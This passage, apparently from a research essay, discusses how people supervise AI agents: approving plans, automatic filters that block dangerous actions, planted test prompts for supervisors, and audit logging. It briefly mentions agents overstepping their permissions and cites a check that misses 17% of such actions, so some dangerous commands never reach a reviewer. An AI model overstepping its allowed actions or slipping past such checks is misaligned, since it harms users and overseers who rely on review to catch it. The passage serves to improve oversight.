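The most direct remedy is to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users will engage with plans. But a dangerous command may not appear in any plan, because the agent chooses it later, when something fails. Yan's "ask" rules also show that reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

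An automatic filter could leave people with the prompts most worth reading. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of those in which the agent had overstepped. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, the check would stop about 40 harmless actions and 17 dangerous ones. About 30% of the 57 actions sent to a reviewer would be dangerous, close to the 39% share of unrequested actions in Yan's experiment, where people blocked most of them. The other three dangerous actions would never reach the reviewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those three could do, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

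Planted test cases would measure how often a supervisor stops something known to be wrong, which an adherence rate cannot do. They could also give supervisors more reason to check. If one prompt in 20 were a test and failing it had consequences, a programmer could not assume that the next prompt was harmless. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tests would have to be frequent, because the benefit of a visible failure may disappear after one correct task. Their participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of that gain may come from practice, but it is a reason to tell people their results.

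A public agency could do something similar by occasionally showing staff a closed case with a deliberately wrong score. It should not do this with live cases, because if staff missed the error, someone could be wrongfully detained or a child could be left in danger.

Requiring people to give reasons only for rejections can backfire because the paperwork discourages even justified overrides, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Asking for reasons after a random sample of approvals would spread the burden more evenly and show whether the person had understood the request. Many users lack even a basic record of what their agents did. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

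Green's demand for evidence implies trials before deployment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what such a trial should measure: whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the damage gets repaired. The trial also has to last longer than the typical one in Wang and Baiocchi's review, because Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts.
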